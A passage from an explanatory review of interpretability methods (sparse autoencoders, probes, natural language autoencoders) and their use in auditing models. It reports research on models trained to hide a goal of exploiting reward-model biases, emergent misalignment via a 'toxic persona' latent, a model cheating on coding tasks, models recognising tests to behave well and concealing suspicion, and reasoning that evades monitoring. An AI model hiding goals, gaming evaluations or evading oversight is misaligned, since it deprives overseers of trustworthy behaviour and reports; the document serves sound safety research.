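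In another comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only each layer's strongest neurons and trained a linear correction to make up for the rest. This preserved Gemma 3 4B's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. However, the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve predictions, which may have given the neurons an advantage.

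### What learned dictionaries add

The same study contains some of the best evidence in favour of learned latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the best detector of each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while for neurons it almost never did. Neurons still scored 0.988 out of 1 on a standard classification measure, so that measure would not have revealed the difference. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases, still far less often than for the latents.

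Latents can also separate concepts that neurons combine. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22, which has no single neuron for red. The transcoder has latents that each mix two to four neurons and respond only to red. Neurons are also less coherent than latents across their whole activation range, although the two are comparable at their strongest activations.

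The researchers are not sure how far the model represents the phrases and the colour as separate features. But a model could use a combination of neurons as a feature without having a single neuron for it, so a list of neurons would miss that feature. On this view, a dictionary can be useful without being canonical, provided that researchers check which latents recur across seeds and what happens when they change those latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents carry most of the signal, which suggests that such a check would keep the more important part of the dictionary.

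The results from transcoders may not apply to the residual stream, where Anthropic and OpenAI trained their largest dictionaries. A transcoder imitates an MLP, so its latents would naturally resemble the MLP's neurons. The residual stream has no neurons and no preferred axes, so a researcher studying what information it holds at a given layer needs another way to choose directions.

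## Latents in investigations of model behaviour, against other tools

A dictionary can help investigators even if its directions are not the model's own units. It only has to lead them to an explanation that they would otherwise have missed and can then check by other means. Anthropic tested this in 2025. One group of researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

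### The auditing game

Anthropic calls this test an auditing game. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a version that uses a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its hidden goal concerns reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The model tries to do whatever it believes a reward model will score highly, even where the high score is a mistake. Researchers instilled this goal in two stages:

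1. They trained the model on text that included made-up documents about a fictitious study from the University of Oxford. The study lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Others are not, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.
2. They used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

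To win, the auditor must show that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in reward models. Noticing one of these habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, is not enough.

Whether an autoencoder helped depended on its training text. In an earlier Anthropic study, AI agents playing the game could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford study.

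Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with this result. The autoencoder may be doing little more than an elaborate search for incriminating documents. It may also lack a latent for a concept that is rare in its training text, or that the model pieced together from many documents. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries were also weak on rare concepts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the same research, adds that a real model's misbehaviour might come from extremely rare data, or from no specific data at all.

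### From bad advice to a toxic persona

In June 2025, OpenAI used an autoencoder to investigate emergent misalignment, a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to get money, a model fine-tuned only on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

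Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so the team suspected that training was drawing on something already present in the model.

To find out what it was, they trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's original training text. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, an approach called model diffing:

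1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers, and calculated how much each latent's average value had risen.
2. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They added each candidate's decoder direction to the original GPT-4o's activations. They kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
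4. They subtracted the same directions from the misaligned models' activations to see whether the models' behaviour improved.
5. They read the texts that activate these ten latents most strongly.

The latent with the strongest effect had ranked tenth by increase in activation. The texts that activate it most strongly are largely quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Most of the other nine latents concern sarcasm or fiction, including one that responds to long passages of satirical bad advice.

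Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens these characters because they make wrong answers more likely, and the rest of their behaviour then appears too. An investigator who knew only that the model had seen insecure code would have had little reason to train a probe for sarcasm.

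Some support for this explanation comes from outside the autoencoder. The reasoning model o3-mini writes out its thoughts before answering, and after the team rewarded it for wrong answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" in these thoughts. Models rewarded for correct answers mentioned such characters much less often.

The ten latents also have different effects. The toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make it less accurate, while one of the sarcasm latents caused factual errors. No fine-tuned model's mixture of bad behaviours matched the effect of any single latent. The researchers said they had a limited understanding of how the latents relate to behaviour.

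### Detecting and repairing misalignment

Among the models OpenAI studied, the rise in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the others. It was also detectable before the 44 questions showed any misalignment. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent's activation had already risen substantially with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

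The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the 44 questions but was more deceptive on other tests.

However, the team found this latent by starting with a known problem and questions that reveal it. To see how much depended on the questions, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read through. They still needed the questions to confirm that these latents affect misalignment.

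Wang and colleagues recommend repairing a misaligned model with further fine-tuning, which doesn't use the autoencoder. They fine-tuned the model that had become misaligned through insecure code on secure code instead. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours did not return fully to their original levels.

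The researchers acknowledged this was a relatively easy case. They already knew about the behaviour, a model could grade it, the fine-tuning was brief, and they had reason to expect misalignment to be among the largest changes inside the model. However, they reported faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler methods for finding directions, and thought latents could contribute to an early-warning system.

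In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single latent produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal.

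They then searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for the origin of these latents. The documents they retrieved contained recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. This fits OpenAI's explanation of where the personas come from, although it doesn't prove that the models learned the behaviour from these stories.

### Probes on 113 datasets

In the OpenAI study, researchers used the autoencoder to work out what to look for. Investigators who already know what they are looking for can train a probe instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes trained on latents outperform probes trained on raw activations.

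They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. For each task, they recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B on the last token of each text. To build a probe from an autoencoder, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to those latents. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

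Trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test result makes them look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a comparison they call a "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and then recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods to choose from and once with autoencoder probes added.

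Having an extra method to choose from can lower the final score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on the validation data and an autoencoder probe scores 0.92, so the researcher picks the autoencoder probe. If it then scores 0.88 on the test data, where logistic regression would have scored 0.90, adding the probe has lowered the final score by 0.02.

With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team had expected this, because a probe with enough data has little need of help from a dictionary. They thought that latents would be more useful under four harder conditions:

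- very little training data, down to two examples
- one class much rarer than the other
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test texts that differ from the training texts, for example because they are in another language

Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first three conditions. In the fourth, they often did worse than logistic regression.

For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the team translated the texts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it was inactive on the French phrase. Unlike the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded in many languages, this latent represented something closer to an English expression than a concept.

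An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset. It combined information from all the tokens of a text by taking each latent's highest value. Its baseline did the same with each coordinate of the raw activations, which works poorly because the individual coordinates have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues added a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. The result depended heavily on what they compared:

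| Autoencoder probe | Standard probe | Share of tasks the autoencoder won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value across tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, chosen on validation data | Last token or learned attention, chosen the same way | 8.7% |

The second and third rows cover 60 of the tasks. Much of the substantial advantage that autoencoders show on some tasks in the second comparison comes from using more tokens, which a reader could not tell from that comparison alone.

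The researchers also looked for an advantage in the latents' readable labels. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical judgements. Many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of CoLA's labels. Another latent revealed a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts ended in a full stop more often.

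But logistic regression on the raw activations exposed the same two problems. The researchers found the CoLA errors by examining where the classifier disagreed with the labels. They found the other flaw by running the classifier on ordinary text and seeing that it was most active on punctuation. The latent's one clear advantage was that it classified the mislabelled CoLA sentences more accurately than the other methods.

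These results cover one use of autoencoders, and they show that existing dictionaries rarely help with a task that has labelled examples. The comparison doesn't measure how close a dictionary is to the model's true features because, as Kantamneni and colleagues note, even a dictionary of those features might improve probes only slightly.

### Known targets and unknown ones

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes built from a few readable latents mostly did not work better on unfamiliar text, contrary to what the team had expected. It reports similarly poor results on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

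Nanda and colleagues give an example of a simpler tool that worked, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Misaligned behaviour in these tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues point out that autoencoders did no better at this than ordinary steering. In AxBench, a simple difference between average activations also steered models better than latents did.

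The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a case in which more elaborate tools had been useless and the method that worked was to "subtract the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts".

The main reply to these comparisons is that a probe or a difference between prompts requires researchers to choose a concept in advance. DeepMind's team accepts this, calling sparse autoencoders "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but recommending that researchers build a dataset when they already know what they want to study. It credits autoencoders with several discoveries, including latents that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents made models give made-up answers when they lacked the facts, or answer "I don't know" to simple questions.

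Latents can also help when researchers know the behaviour but not its cause. In November 2025, Anthropic reported preliminary results on why a model gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test correctly. When the researchers added a statement of harmful intent to each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

Using latents from a crosscoder, researchers found that the model's attention to the correct answer dropped when latents for harm and refusal interacted. Steering against a single refusal latent restored accuracy to 93%. A probe for refusal could have shown that refusal was present, but the researchers used the latents to find a specific interaction between refusal and harm.

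A probe can help find a concept as well as test for one. A researcher can train a probe on a rough category, such as good and bad answers, and then look at what else activates it, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with punctuation. They note that such a probe finds only the most relevant direction, while a dictionary can separate several contributing concepts. In OpenAI's study, the dictionary separated the toxic persona from several kinds of sarcasm.

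### Natural language autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also have a rival for unsupervised discovery. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which replace the list of latent values with a written description. Both parts of such an autoencoder start as copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and computes a vector R(z). Training minimises the squared error:

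‖h − R(z)‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to lower this error. The verbaliser affects the error only through the words it writes, so it is trained with reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a lower error.

Without initial training, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text, then trained both parts on these summaries and the matching activations. After this training, the system explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6 to 0.8. Sparse dictionaries had explained at least 0.65, but on a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

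The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so training could have led the two parts to use a code that people can't read. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about general themes were correct more often than specific claims, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur on several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

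Researchers can't check a claim about the model's thoughts by reading the text, as they can with a claim about the text itself. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could make inferences that go beyond the activation. A sparse autoencoder computes each latent's value with a simple operation, so it has less scope to add information that isn't in the activation, although a person or model can still label the latent incorrectly.

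Anthropic therefore uses the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The team then suspected faulty training examples, and found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

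In another case from the audit of Opus 4.6, sparse latents helped check the hypothesis. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this explanation, because latents for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem and outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

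Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for suspicions that the model didn't express. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, but these signs generally became less common when the researchers made test prompts more realistic.

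### The auditing game again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text that did not include the documents about the Oxford study. When auditors had no access to the model's training data, those with the natural language autoencoder won 12–15% of the time, while those without that autoencoder won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

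The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any version of the game. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none that clearly represented biases in reward models. In a typical win with the other method, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of its activations, which described the habit as a known bias of reward models.

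The natural language autoencoder had one advantage in this comparison. Its two parts started as copies of the model under investigation, which had been trained on text about the Oxford study, so they may have contained the answer from the start. The sparse autoencoder had to learn its directions from activations on general text. An auditor of a real model could have the same advantage, but the result doesn't show that text is a better way to represent activations in general.

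Ordinary search was more effective than either method when auditors had the right data. Auditors who had only the first-stage training text often searched it for "reward model" and found the fictitious study almost immediately. Auditors with all the training data were less successful, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and searched there. The natural language autoencoder improved these auditors' results, but it didn't help auditors find significantly more of the model's odd habits.

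Natural language autoencoders also take far more compute to run. Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about five million tokens. The team considers it impractical to do this for longer conversations. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes need so little compute that they might be able to monitor every token during training.

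### Changed priorities at DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's team said in a statement on 1 December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems that matter for safety, using a measurable task to test whether a method helps. McDougall and Conmy, the first two names on *Gemma Scope 2*, co-wrote the statement with Chughtai and others. Chughtai and Bushnaq had earlier argued that interpreting activations might be "doomed".

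Nanda and colleagues write that dictionary learning has made "limited progress towards reverse-engineering at best", with a large approximation error that shows no sign of going away. They still call decomposing activations into useful components an important problem. But they reject lower reconstruction error as the measure of progress, because nobody knows how low the error must be or what a given reduction makes possible.

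The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. It was still enthusiastic about testing them in auditing games. It also said it couldn't rule out that more ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed, and it didn't think such work should stop.

One reader objected that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, and that their practical value is nearly impossible to foresee. The statement concedes that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it says too many will probably do so anyway because they find such work the most appealing.

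Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change in priorities a year later, on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team historically focused on a long-term effort to understand models fully "by decomposing them into interpretable components" and explaining how the components interact. Over the previous year, according to Lindsey, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though Anthropic had published work on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders as recently as June. The team is also studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

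Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computer systems. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written reasoning may not reveal. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.
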